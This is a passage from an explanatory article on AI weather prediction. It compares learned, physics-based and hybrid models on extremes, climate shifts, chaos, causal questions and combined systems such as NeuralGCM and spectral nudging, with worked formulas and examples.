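ECMWF has also used this approach to reconstruct past weather. Its model, AIFS-DOP, estimated the state of the atmosphere every six hours from 1981 to 2022 on a grid of about 112 kilometres. According to ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis*, the trained model produced all 42 years of estimates in one working day. Each estimate uses only observations from the preceding 30 hours, and ECMWF did not use reanalysis as a training target.

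Nobody had built the balance between wind and pressure into AIFS-DOP, so ECMWF's researchers checked whether it had learned it. Lean, Alexe and colleagues, in *Field campaign data in observation-driven AI weather prediction*, give a formula for such a test. It calculates the effect of the Earth's rotation from the predicted weather:

f = (v · ∂Φ/∂x − u · ∂Φ/∂y) / (u² + v²)

Here u and v are the west and south winds, Φ is the height of the pressure surface multiplied by gravity, and x is the distance eastwards. The earlier example, with a drop of 200 metres over 1,000 kilometres and a west wind of 17 metres per second, gives the correct value for Hamburg, about 0.000117. If a network predicted the same slope with a wind of 25 metres per second, the result would be 0.000078, which is the value for about 33° north, in North Africa. That wind and that slope would not belong together over Hamburg.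 (The match should not be perfect everywhere, because real winds depart from this balance near the ground and in tightly curved storms.)

ECMWF reports that AIFS-DOP reproduced many of the expected relationships, including how the effect of rotation changes with latitude. The reconstruction also showed storm tracks, El Niño events and the long-term warming.

The researchers then compared AIFS-DOP with measurements that had not been used in its training or in ERA5. Its errors for high-altitude winds were close to ERA5's at a matching resolution. For some surface variables, it was less accurate than ERA5, which uses a physics-based system from 2016, but more accurate than ERA5's predecessor, ERA-Interim, which uses one from 2006. ERA5 had an advantage here because it also draws on later observations.

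AIFS-DOP was too humid in some very dry parts of the atmosphere, including the polar regions and the stratosphere. It contained less small-scale motion than ERA5, represented parts of the north–south circulation less well, and made hurricanes too weak. The coarse grid explains the weak hurricanes, but probably not the excess humidity.

### The price of independence so far

Learned models lose the least skill from doing without physics-based systems when they forecast conditions close to the ground, in places with many instruments and for the next few hours. Zhao and colleagues built ObsCast, a regional system with a grid of about 5 kilometres, from satellite, radar, station and balloon data, without output from a physics-based model. Over the United States, it predicted conditions near the ground better than the HRRR, HRES and the GFS for most variables up to 18 hours ahead. The main exception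 was temperature beyond 14 hours, for which the HRRR was slightly better at the stations. ObsCast's advantage for rain lasted only four to eight hours. Its errors also grew along the Canadian border, where it lacked continuous information about the weather arriving from outside its area.

Learned models still forecast global weather several days ahead substantially worse when they are trained without physics-based data. Models trained on ERA5 beat the IFS at forecasting the large-scale weather aloft, while GraphDOP, which is trained without such data, falls slightly behind the IFS after about a day and a half. The missing physics may not explain the whole difference, because AI-DOP, the project that produced GraphDOP, is young, uses only some of the available observations, and has improved its scores quickly.

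Some developers are adding raw observations while continuing to use physics-based analyses. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) presents a Google model that combines the two. The model's upper-air forecasts are roughly 5% better than its predecessor's, equivalent to about six hours of lead time. ECMWF likewise presents AIFS-DOP as a complement to conventional reanalysis, and expects ERA5 and ERA6 to keep supplying the training data for the leading learned models.

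## Record events, warmer climates and what-if questions

Learned models beat physics-based ones on scores averaged over thousands of forecasts, most of them for weather that resembles something in the training archive. The conservation laws in the IFS do not depend on that archive, so they should hold just as well in a storm stronger than any on record, but there is no such assurance for what a network has learned. Researchers have therefore tested learned models on record-breaking events, warmer and colder climates, and artificial disturbances that no archive contains.

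### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) defines records separately for each grid cell on land and each calendar month. If Hamburg's highest August temperature in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 was 36 °C, any higher August value in the test year counts as a heat record. Outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring cells and successive times count separately, so one heatwave can produce many records.

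The researchers compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, another learned model. Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature near the ground better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind better. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest errors at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The same was true for 2018, and when versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from ECMWF's operational analysis.

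The networks' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, while HRES's error for cold records stayed nearly constant. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this to an "implicit ceiling" at the most extreme values in the training data. If a network never forecasts more than 36 °C for Hamburg, it will be at least 1 °C too cool on a day that reaches 37 °C and at least 4 °C too cool on a day that reaches 40 °C.

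Part of this pattern would appear even without a ceiling. Suppose that on Monday the possible temperatures for Saturday have an average of 34 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A network that minimises squared error should forecast 34 °C. The temperature will pass 36 °C on about one such Saturday in six, and on those Saturdays it will average about 37 °C. On those days the network's forecast is about 3 °C too low on average, and the error grows by 1 °C for each extra degree in the record.

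That doesn't explain why HRES did better. If each HRES forecast were a random pick from the same possible temperatures, the forecasts would also average 34 °C on those Saturdays, with extra scatter. HRES could beat the network on those days only if it had better information about them or tended to forecast extremes too often.

### Misses and false alarms

A score that covers only record days rewards a model for forecasting too many extremes, because it ignores false alarms. Zhang and colleagues recognised this problem and ran further checks that do count false alarms, and HRES still beat the networks. But Zhang is also a co-author of a later study that reached a more mixed result. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora in 2022.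 All four models started from the same analyses. For every 100 heat records that occurred, their forecasts up to ten days ahead contained, in round numbers:

| Model | Heat records forecast | Correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecast the most records, but about two-thirds of its warnings were wrong. For cold and wind, HRES forecast roughly the right number of records, while the networks again forecast far too few.

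The ranking depends on how a score weights missed records and false alarms. On squared error over record days alone, HRES generally came first, as it had in the earlier study. Threshold-weighted squared error instead counts every case where the forecast or the outcome exceeds the record, and it penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. If the record is 36 °C, a forecast of 35 °C on a day that reaches 37 °C gets a penalty of 1, while a forecast of 37 °C on a day that reaches 35 °C gets a penalty of 3. At longer lead times, HRES did considerably worse on this score than all three networks. When Biegert and colleagues corrected each model's systematic errors before scoring it, no model was consistently best. The forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather's contained the least.

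A user can choose between the models by comparing the cost of following each one. In the earlier heatwave example, preparing costs a city 1 and a missed event costs it 20. Per 100 records, following HRES then costs 152 for preparations and 47 × 20 = 940 for misses, or 1,092 in total. Following Aurora costs 38 for preparations and 73 × 20 = 1,460 for misses, or 1,498 in total. If a missed event costs only 2, following Aurora costs 184 and following HRES costs 246. On these figures, following HRES is cheaper when a missed record costs more than about four times as much as preparing.

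### Ensembles and record heat

All the networks in these comparisons produce single forecasts that tend towards the average of the possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records because they train on the same archive. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested this for heat over land in 2022 by comparing the IFS ensemble with WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (a later Google model).

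One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if a record is set and 0.09 if not. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

The physics-based ensemble also missed more records completely. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of its forecasts, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all the IFS forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, but the learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

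These misses may not come from a fault in the equations. Wessel and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction that shifts and widens the IFS ensemble's range according to past errors. This reduced the share of completely missed records to 9–16%, as low as for the learned ensembles. The corrected IFS still had a worse Brier score than either learned ensemble.

The result also depends on which dataset defines a record. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles no longer led consistently, and the IFS was better at predicting records three days ahead. When scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles were better again, by 7–10% three days ahead and 16–19% three and a half days ahead.

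Learned ensembles can forecast heat records at least as well as the physics-based ensemble of 2022, which had a coarser grid than today's. But temperature is one of the easier cases because it varies smoothly, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to cyclones or extreme rain. Zhang's conference slides show mixed results for individual events. Learned models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heatwave of the same year.

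### A training set without strong cyclones

A local record may still resemble events from elsewhere in a network's training data. A temperature never recorded in Hamburg can be ordinary in Seville, and many learned models apply the same weights everywhere on the globe. Testing a network on an entirely new kind of event requires removing every example of it from the training data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained Nvidia's FourCastNet on data without strong tropical cyclones. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. From the ERA5 data for 1979–2015, they removed every state in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the archive, including nearly all cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest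 on the usual scale. As a control, they made a training set of the same size by removing other weather at random and keeping all the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random weights.

The test used 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals in ERA5, which corresponds roughly to category 5. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour in a day. The networks trained on strong cyclones predicted this about a day late, and almost all of their 255 forecasts went below 970 hectopascals. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then stayed above 980 hectopascals.

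The other storms gave similar results. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted some intensification on the first day, but it slowed sharply near 988 hectopascals, the limit of their training data. When they started from a storm already stronger than that, they forecast that it would weaken. Someone relying on such a forecast would expect only a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming.

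Ordinary tests did not reveal this failure. Networks trained with and without strong cyclones were about equally accurate for global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the strongest cyclones. The control networks did well on category 5 storms, so the smaller training set didn't cause the failure.

Training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped networks forecast them in another. Sun and colleagues trained further networks on data that excluded strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. These networks predicted that the unseen storms would intensify, and forecast pressures well below 970 hectopascals for many of them. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those from the network trained on the full data.

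The reduced archive still contained many mid-latitude storms below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. A network seems able to transfer what it has learned between storms that work in the same way, even across oceans. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar success, GraphCast's forecast of Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024, which may have resembled past extremes in other regions.

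The study also shows that a good forecast can violate a basic physical relationship. In a tropical cyclone, well above the ground, the pressure force balances the effects of rotation and of the air's curved path:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the storm's centre and V is the speed of the wind around it, while g and f stand for gravity and the Earth's rotation as before. At 20° north, with a wind of 40 metres per second 100 kilometres from the centre, the right-hand side is 0.016 + 0.002 = 0.018, so the pressure surface must slope by about 180 metres per 100 kilometres. ERA5's cyclones satisfy this balance, but FourCastNet's violate it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the network trained on strong cyclones. The missing balance therefore can't be the main reason for the failed forecasts, and enforcing it might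 not fix them.

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an early model, partly because it needed little enough compute to train 25 times. Newer models forecast cyclones better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models among them had a larger relative advantage over the IFS ensemble near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But these models were trained on archives that include strong cyclones, so their success does not show that they could forecast such storms without those examples.

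### Warmer and colder climates

A warmer climate shifts ordinary days as well as extremes. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow and colleagues (2024) ran ten-day forecasts with the AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The starting conditions for 2049 came from a physics-based climate simulation and were, averaged globally, about 1.5 °C warmer than those for 2023.

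When started from the 2049 states, the AIFS cooled the globe by 0.04 °C a day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07 °C a day, towards the climate of the training period. This does little harm to a forecast for tomorrow, and Sun and colleagues describe the models' short-term skill in the changed climates as relatively robust. But after ten days the cooling reaches about 0.4 °C for the AIFS and 0.7 °C for Pangu-Weather, which by then has lost almost half of the extra warmth.

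A related error appears under present conditions. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined winter temperatures over land in the Northern Hemisphere. FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather forecasts for 2020–2025 were too cold on average and resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, or as much as 20 to 30 years earlier in some regions, including the eastern United States. ACE2, a learned climate model, had the same kind of bias.

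Newer models have not removed the problem. *WIND* (2026) found that when a learned model was started from a warmer and wetter state, it drifted back towards its training climate and so greatly underestimated an extreme event. Forcing the model to keep the higher global averages at every step prevented the drift. The model then filled in the local weather, but its users had to specify how warm the world was.

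*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several learned climate models simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 when given the sea surface temperatures. The models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional physics-based model, although some underestimated the warming. But their predictions diverged in tests outside the training conditions, so at least some of them must be wrong there.

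Some learned models carry over to another climate. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test* (2026) tested a learned ocean model on conditions from 6,000 years ago, as simulated by a physics-based model. The learned model captured the ocean's large-scale patterns, seasons and variability, but reproduced interactions in the ocean's interior less well. The test was mild because the ancient climate differed mostly in where and when the heat arrived, and rarely required values far outside the training range. As training continued, lower squared error didn't always bring better results on the ancient climate.

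An older experiment suggests why the range of training data matters. In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018), a network replaced a climate model's formulas for clouds. It handled a new pattern of sea temperatures that differed by up to 3 °C from those in its training data, and it did better than the conventional formulas in that test. But when the whole ocean warmed by up to 4 °C, the network failed in the much warmer climates. After training on both the original and the warmest climate, it worked at both extremes and in between. Weather archives have no data from 2049, so the extra examples have to come from physics-based simulations.

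### Adding a heat source

Climate tests change conditions across the whole globe at once, but an experimenter can also make one local change and compare the model's response with theory. Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran four such experiments on Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*.

One of Hakim and Masanam's experiments added a constant source of heat in the tropics. Pangu-Weather has no heating term to change, so an experimenter has to imitate the heat by altering the simulated weather between the network's steps. Another experiment tested how wind and pressure adjust to each other. Lowering a pressure surface in one place without changing the wind puts the air there out of balance, and the air should then move until the forces balance again. Pangu-Weather's responses agreed with what meteorologists expect, from the adjustment over a few hours to steady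 patterns more than ten days after the heating began. Hakim and Masanam concluded that the network encodes realistic physics in these experiments.

This is good evidence that learned models do more than match new weather to similar maps in the archive, since the disturbances didn't resemble natural weather. AIFS-DOP's success with the balance between wind and pressure is further evidence. But FourCastNet's cyclones show that passing one physical test doesn't guarantee passing another, and Hakim and Masanam found agreement with known patterns but didn't check whether the details fell within the range that physics-based models produce.

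Researchers now use such experiments to search for dangerous weather. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, while Hurricane Sandy struck the US East Coast in 2012. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for small changes in the atmosphere that would have turned Fiona into a storm like Sandy. They used a differentiable weather model, which let them calculate how each change in the starting state affects the outcome. The altered Fiona turned west like Sandy, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They found similar storms by altering four other hurricanes. No observation can confirm that the real atmosphere would have responded this way.

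### Do small errors grow fast enough?

Chaos provides another test. In the real atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, so each halving of the starting error adds less useful forecast time than the one before. If the first halving adds two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, all the halvings together can add only four days. Meteorologists call this hard limit the butterfly effect in its strict sense. The earlier rough calculation had no such limit because it assumed that every halving added two days, which would let forecasters extend their forecasts indefinitely by measuring more precisely.

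The meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the butterfly effect. Tiny errors grew at the same slow rate as larger ones, so the network seriously overstates the benefit of very precise measurements. For errors of realistic size, learned and physics-based models behave similarly, so this fault need not harm everyday forecasts. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather strongly damps random disturbances in its very first step, perhaps because the network loses them when it compresses the weather state.

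*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the networks' accuracy and their lack of a butterfly effect have the same cause. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest processes, so a network can learn how these processes usually affect large-scale weather without reproducing their rapid error growth.

They tested this idea on a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere with eight slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long time steps made accurate forecasts and had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step developed something like it, but their forecast errors were about seven times as large. Pangu-Weather's networks followed the same pattern. Its 24-hour network alone gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days,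 with no butterfly effect. When only its one-hour network was used, small errors grew much faster and forecasts were useful for just 2.0 days.

The same researchers trained networks to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, so solving the physical equations in reverse requires recreating those lost differences, and tiny errors grow explosively. A network trained on ERA5 still gave useful estimates of past weather up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward for a matching network trained to forecast. Such a network therefore isn't doing a faster version of the physical calculation.

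Ensemble models come somewhat closer to physical behaviour. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared five-day forecasts from GenCast, the AIFS ensemble, FourCastNet 3 and the hybrid NeuralGCM with those from the IFS ensemble, all starting from one date in June 2021. In all four models, errors spread from small features to larger ones, as they should. On scales of thousands of kilometres, differences between forecasts grew about as fast as in the IFS.

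Chen and colleagues conclude that the models still struggle with the fast initial growth of small errors, but their evidence for this is limited. At a scale of 400 kilometres, the three purely learned models began with about as much spread as the IFS, which was already at its maximum, so their errors had no room to grow. Only NeuralGCM began with much less spread, and it did not show the expected growth. The evidence on energy transfer is clearer. The atmosphere transfers some energy from small features to larger ones, and NeuralGCM reproduced this while the purely learned models did not, even though they had realistic amounts of energy at each scale.

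### Why past weather says little about deliberate actions

A world model for checking an AI system has to predict what will happen after the system acts. A weather archive mostly shows what happened when nobody intervened. To see why this matters, write one step of the real atmosphere as

next state = F(x, θ)

where x is the present state of the atmosphere and θ stands for everything else that affects the next one, such as the wetness of the soil or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. A network that receives only x learns what usually follows from x, given the values that θ happened to have in the past.

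If the action changes x, the network can at least produce a forecast from the changed state. If someone warmed the air over the Pacific by 2 °C, the atmosphere would develop just as it would if the same state had arisen naturally. The forecast may still be wrong if the new state is too far from the training data, but Hakim and Masanam's results suggest that Pangu-Weather can handle some unfamiliar states.

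Actions that change θ are harder. Suppose a farming region wants to know how much irrigation would cool a July afternoon. The ground uses some of the energy it receives to evaporate water, and most of the rest warms the air:

H = R − E

R is the energy available at the ground, E is the part that evaporates water, and H is the part that heats the air. If R is 400 watts per square metre, dry soil that uses 50 for evaporation leaves 350 to heat the air, while irrigated soil that uses 250 leaves 150. In a physics-based model, a modeller can make the soil wetter and use the equations to calculate the effects on evaporation, temperature, cloud and wind.

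GraphCast has no input for soil moisture, so it can't be used directly to predict how irrigation would change the temperature. Adding that input would not be enough, because soil in the training data is usually wet from rain, and rainy weather is cool partly because clouds block the sun. Suppose days with wet soil are 6 °C cooler on average, 4 °C because of cloud and 2 °C because of evaporation. A network that has learned only the link between wet soil and temperature will predict that irrigation under a clear sky cools the air by 6 °C, when the true figure is 2 °C. Its forecasts for ordinary weather could still be excellent, since wet soil and cloud normally occur together.

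Statisticians distinguish the two questions by writing P(temperature | wet soil) for what to expect when the soil is found wet, and P(temperature | do(wet soil)) for what to expect if somebody wets it. A network trained to forecast estimates the first. The two can coincide when the network also receives the other causes, such as cloud, and the archive contains enough days with both wet soil and clear skies. Data from regions that already irrigate would help for the same reason. The archive is much less useful for carbon dioxide, because there is no second Earth for comparison and the concentration has risen steadily along with many other changes.

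Physics-based models can also get the answer wrong. A model can calculate the effect of irrigation correctly only if its formulas for soil, evaporation and cloud still hold under the new conditions, and modellers have fitted parts of those formulas to past weather. For instance, the rate at which rising air draws in surrounding air may suit today's showers but be wrong in a much warmer world. A specialist can vary the rate, see how much the answer changes, and look for measurements that would narrow down the rate.

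## Forecasting systems that combine equations and learning

Meteorologists know the equations for large-scale air movement well, but they have to fit the formulas for clouds and showers partly to data. One compromise is to keep the equations and train a neural network to handle the rest, as Google's NeuralGCM does (a GCM, or general circulation model, is a physics-based model of the global atmosphere). Weather services have also tried looser combinations, in which a complete physics-based model runs alongside a learned one. Other researchers use machine learning only to write a formula, which they then put into an ordinary physics-based model.

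### One step of NeuralGCM

NeuralGCM first converts an ERA5 state into the coordinates of its solver, then repeats a short step until it reaches the forecast time. In simplified notation, the step is

next state = x + Δt · [D(x) + N(x)]

Here x is the present state, Δt is the length of the time step, and D and N are rates of change. The solver calculates D from the equations for how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change as air moves around the globe. A neural network calculates N, which represents the effects of everything too small for the grid, along with processes such as radiation and rain.

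The network works on one vertical column of air at a time, with the same weights in every column. According to *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, the network's inputs are the weather in that column, how the weather varies horizontally around it, the incoming sunlight, the sea temperature and the sea ice. Its output is a rate of change for each variable at each height. To save computation, the model typically recalculates these rates only every 30 minutes of simulated time.

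A specialist can read the solver, D, line by line, as in the IFS. The network, N, is a black box, but it cannot move air or water from one column to another, because only the solver does that. Suppose that in one day the solver brings 3 millimetres of water into the air above Hamburg and the network removes 5. Those 5 millimetres must be rain minus evaporation, so a meteorologist can compare the figure with measurements. But the network produces only the difference, which could mean 5 millimetres of rain and no evaporation, or 7 of rain and 2 of evaporation. The conversions into and out of the solver's coordinates also include learned corrections that nobody can read.

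### Training through the solver

Developers of earlier hybrids usually trained the network separately and then inserted it into a finished model. The combination can drift or become unstable because small errors in each step can add up. Suppose one network makes the air 0.1 °C too warm in every step, while another alternates between making it 0.2 °C too warm and 0.2 °C too cool. The first has a lower squared error on single steps, 0.01 against 0.04, but after ten steps it has made the air 1 °C too warm, while the second network's errors have cancelled out.

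NeuralGCM's developers therefore trained the network inside the running model. They wrote the solver in software that calculates derivatives automatically, so training can determine how each weight w affects the forecast after many steps. If S is one complete step of the model, then after two steps

dx₂/dw = ∂S/∂w + (∂S/∂x) · dx₁/dw

The first part is the weight's direct effect on the second step, and the second part is its effect on the first step, carried forward by the solver. If a small change in w warms Hamburg by 0.1 °C per step, and the solver enlarges existing differences by 20% per step, the total effect after two steps is 0.1 + 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.22 °C. Training repeats this calculation over hundreds of steps. It began with six-hour forecasts, because the model was at first too inaccurate for longer ones, and gradually extended them to five days.

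### NeuralGCM's forecasts

NeuralGCM's developers compared 732 of its forecasts from 2020 with those of other systems. Among the single forecasts, NeuralGCM and GraphCast had the lowest errors for the first one to three days, and which was better depended on the variable. NeuralGCM's forecasts were less blurry than those of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, despite its coarser 0.7° grid, but blurrier than those of HRES.

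A separate ensemble version of NeuralGCM, trained on the continuous ranked probability score, beat the ECMWF ensemble of the time for almost all variables, heights and lead times up to 15 days. Its grid spacing was about eight times as wide as the ECMWF ensemble's. By the standards of 2023, NeuralGCM therefore lost little or no accuracy from keeping the equations for large-scale motion.

The equations seem to have helped in other ways. NeuralGCM reproduced the balance between wind and pressure better than GraphCast, whose errors in that balance grew with lead time, though HRES was slightly better than both. When both learned systems were tested on the five years after their training data ended, GraphCast's errors tended to increase over that period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

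### Decades of simulated weather

A climate model has to run for years without drifting into an impossible state. Using observed sea temperatures and sea ice, NeuralGCM finished 35 of 37 two-year runs. A version with a coarser grid finished only 22 of 37 forty-year runs.

The runs that finished were realistic in many respects. All 22 of the forty-year runs reproduced the observed global warming, although the prescribed sea temperatures already include much of it. In a one-year simulation, NeuralGCM produced 83 tropical cyclones, against 86 in ERA5. Output from a far more detailed physics-based model, converted to the same grid, contained 40. NeuralGCM also needed much less computation. It simulated 70,000 days of weather in 24 hours on one chip, while the detailed model simulated 19 days on 13,824 processor cores.

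NeuralGCM did worse in warmer climates. When the developers raised sea temperatures by 1 or 2 °C, it showed some of the changes that climate scientists expect. At 4 °C its response no longer matched those expectations, and the warmed simulations also drifted over time. The solver's equations still hold in a warmer world, so the fault presumably lies in the learned part, which was not trained on warmer climates. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports controlled experiments on a later version, including uniform warming of the sea.

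A later study, *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), fixed the instability by holding the global average of surface pressure constant, which in effect keeps the total mass of the atmosphere constant. All 37 of its runs then remained stable from 1980 to 2023. This fix was possible because surface pressure is an explicit variable with a known physical meaning.

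*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) notes that NeuralGCM also has no input for greenhouse gases or aerosols and no separate land model. A user can't directly use it to test what more carbon dioxide or wetter soil would do, even though its solver is readable.

Rain was another weakness, since ERA5's rainfall depends on the IFS's convection scheme. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) trained a version on satellite measurements of rain as well as ERA5. This version forecast rain substantially better than the ECMWF ensemble, despite its coarse grid. The developers still had to train several copies from different random weights and choose the most stable.

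### Pooling two ensembles

NOAA's Hybrid-GEFS combines the 31 forecasts of the learned AIGEFS with 31 from the physics-based GEFS into one ensemble of 62, without changing either model. If 20 of the learned forecasts and 10 of the physics-based ones predict rain, the pooled probability of rain is 30/62, or 48%.

Pooling can help even when one ensemble is worse than the other. Suppose the average of the learned forecasts has a typical error of 1.8 °C, the physics-based average has one of 2.0 °C, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of both then has a typical error of

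√[(1.8² + 2.0² + 2ρ · 1.8 · 2.0)/4]

With ρ = 0.6 this is 1.7 °C, better than either. With ρ = 0.9 it is about 1.85 °C, and the learned ensemble alone would do better. The benefit depends on the two ensembles making different mistakes, but they share some sources of error. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* states that the AIGEFS starts from the GEFS's initial states and that NOAA fine-tuned it on analyses from its own data assimilation system.

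insideHPC reported NOAA's early finding that the pooled ensemble beat both of its parts, but did not include the margin. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than the scores ECMWF has published for its own hybrids.

A meteorologist can examine the physics-based half of the ensemble as before, but when the two halves disagree, she can trace the reasons only in that half.

### Steering the physics-based model

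ECMWF has tested a closer combination, in which a learned forecast corrects the IFS while it runs. Canadian researchers had already done this with GraphCast and their own physics-based model. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, add one term to the IFS's equations for temperature and for the rotation of the wind:

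∂X/∂t = (the usual terms) − (X_IFS − X_AIFS)/τ

τ is 12 hours. The term applies only to patterns more than 2,000 kilometres across and only below the stratosphere, where the learned models' advantage lies, and it takes effect gradually over the first half-day. If the IFS is 1 °C warmer than the AIFS over a large part of the Atlantic, the term cools it by 1/12 °C per hour. Each step of 7.5 minutes removes about 1% of the difference. If nothing else changed, 37% of the difference would remain after 12 hours, so the IFS's own physics still influences the large-scale weather. Smaller features, such as the core of a storm, continue to develop according to the equations.

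Each of the 50 IFS forecasts is steered toward a different AIFS forecast from the same starting state, so that the ensemble doesn't become too narrow. In tests from October 2025 to May 2026, steering extended useful forecasts by up to two days in the tropics and about half a day elsewhere. The steered ensemble predicted large-scale weather about as well as the AIFS ensemble, although the AIFS remained better at predicting temperature in the tropics.

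The main reason to run the computationally demanding physics-based model as well is local detail. The steered ensemble forecast wind near the ground better than the AIFS did, and it kept the IFS's stronger cyclones. After the first 12 hours, both the ordinary and the steered IFS underestimated the highest winds in tropical cyclones by about 5–8 metres per second, compared with 12–15 for the AIFS ensemble. Steering also improved the IFS's storm tracks between days three and six, a gain equivalent to 12 to 24 hours of lead time. The AIFS still had the best tracks and was much better at forecasting temperature near the ground. The extra term increased the computation needed to run the IFS by about 9%.

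*Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on single forecasts over 21 months. The method extended forecast skill by 12–18 hours outside the tropics and by up to a day and a half within them. It also reduced the number of very poor six-day forecasts from 32 to 17 over Europe, North America and East Asia combined.

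Steering could make the physics-based model harder to check, because the learned forecast might hide mistakes in the formulas. The researchers tested this by doubling the rate at which rising plumes draw in surrounding air, a change known to worsen large-scale forecasts. The damage was still clearly visible with steering. For temperature and wind higher up, it was only about half as large as without steering, but for humidity near the ground it was about the same. The researchers warn that steering could mask smaller changes, and recommend that developers keep testing the IFS without it.

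All the IFS's equations remain readable under this scheme, and a specialist can record how strongly the extra term pulls the forecast at each moment. But the term adds or removes heat without a physical cause, and the only explanation is that the AIFS predicted something else.

### A formula for cloud cover

Machine learning can also produce formulas that a person can read. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023), Grundner, Beucler and colleagues looked for a formula for the share of an 80-kilometre grid cell covered by cloud. They used data from a physics-based simulation with a grid of about 2.5 kilometres, fine enough to represent individual storms.

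The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for formulas. The user supplies operations such as addition and division. The software starts with random formulas, keeps those that are accurate and short, and combines and alters them to make new ones. The search left about 600 candidates. The researchers then picked formulas that were accurate, understandable and mostly consistent with physical rules. One such rule is that more humidity should never mean less cloud.

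For air at the average temperature of the data, with no cloud ice and the same humidity above and below, the chosen formula is approximately

C = 0.44 + 1.16·(RH − 0.60) + 2.03·(RH − 0.60)² − 1/(q/1.16 + 1.06)

C is the cloud cover, RH the relative humidity and q the cloud water in milligrams per kilogram of air. If q is 10, a relative humidity of 80% gives a cloud cover of 65%, and 90% gives 87%. As the cloud water disappears, the last term approaches −0.94, which brings the cloud cover down to zero at 80% humidity. The full version also has terms for temperature, cloud ice and how humidity changes with height. In the ice term, a gram of ice counts as much as nearly four grams of water, which a cloud physicist can dispute.

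The researchers trained neural networks on the same data, so the price of readability can be measured:

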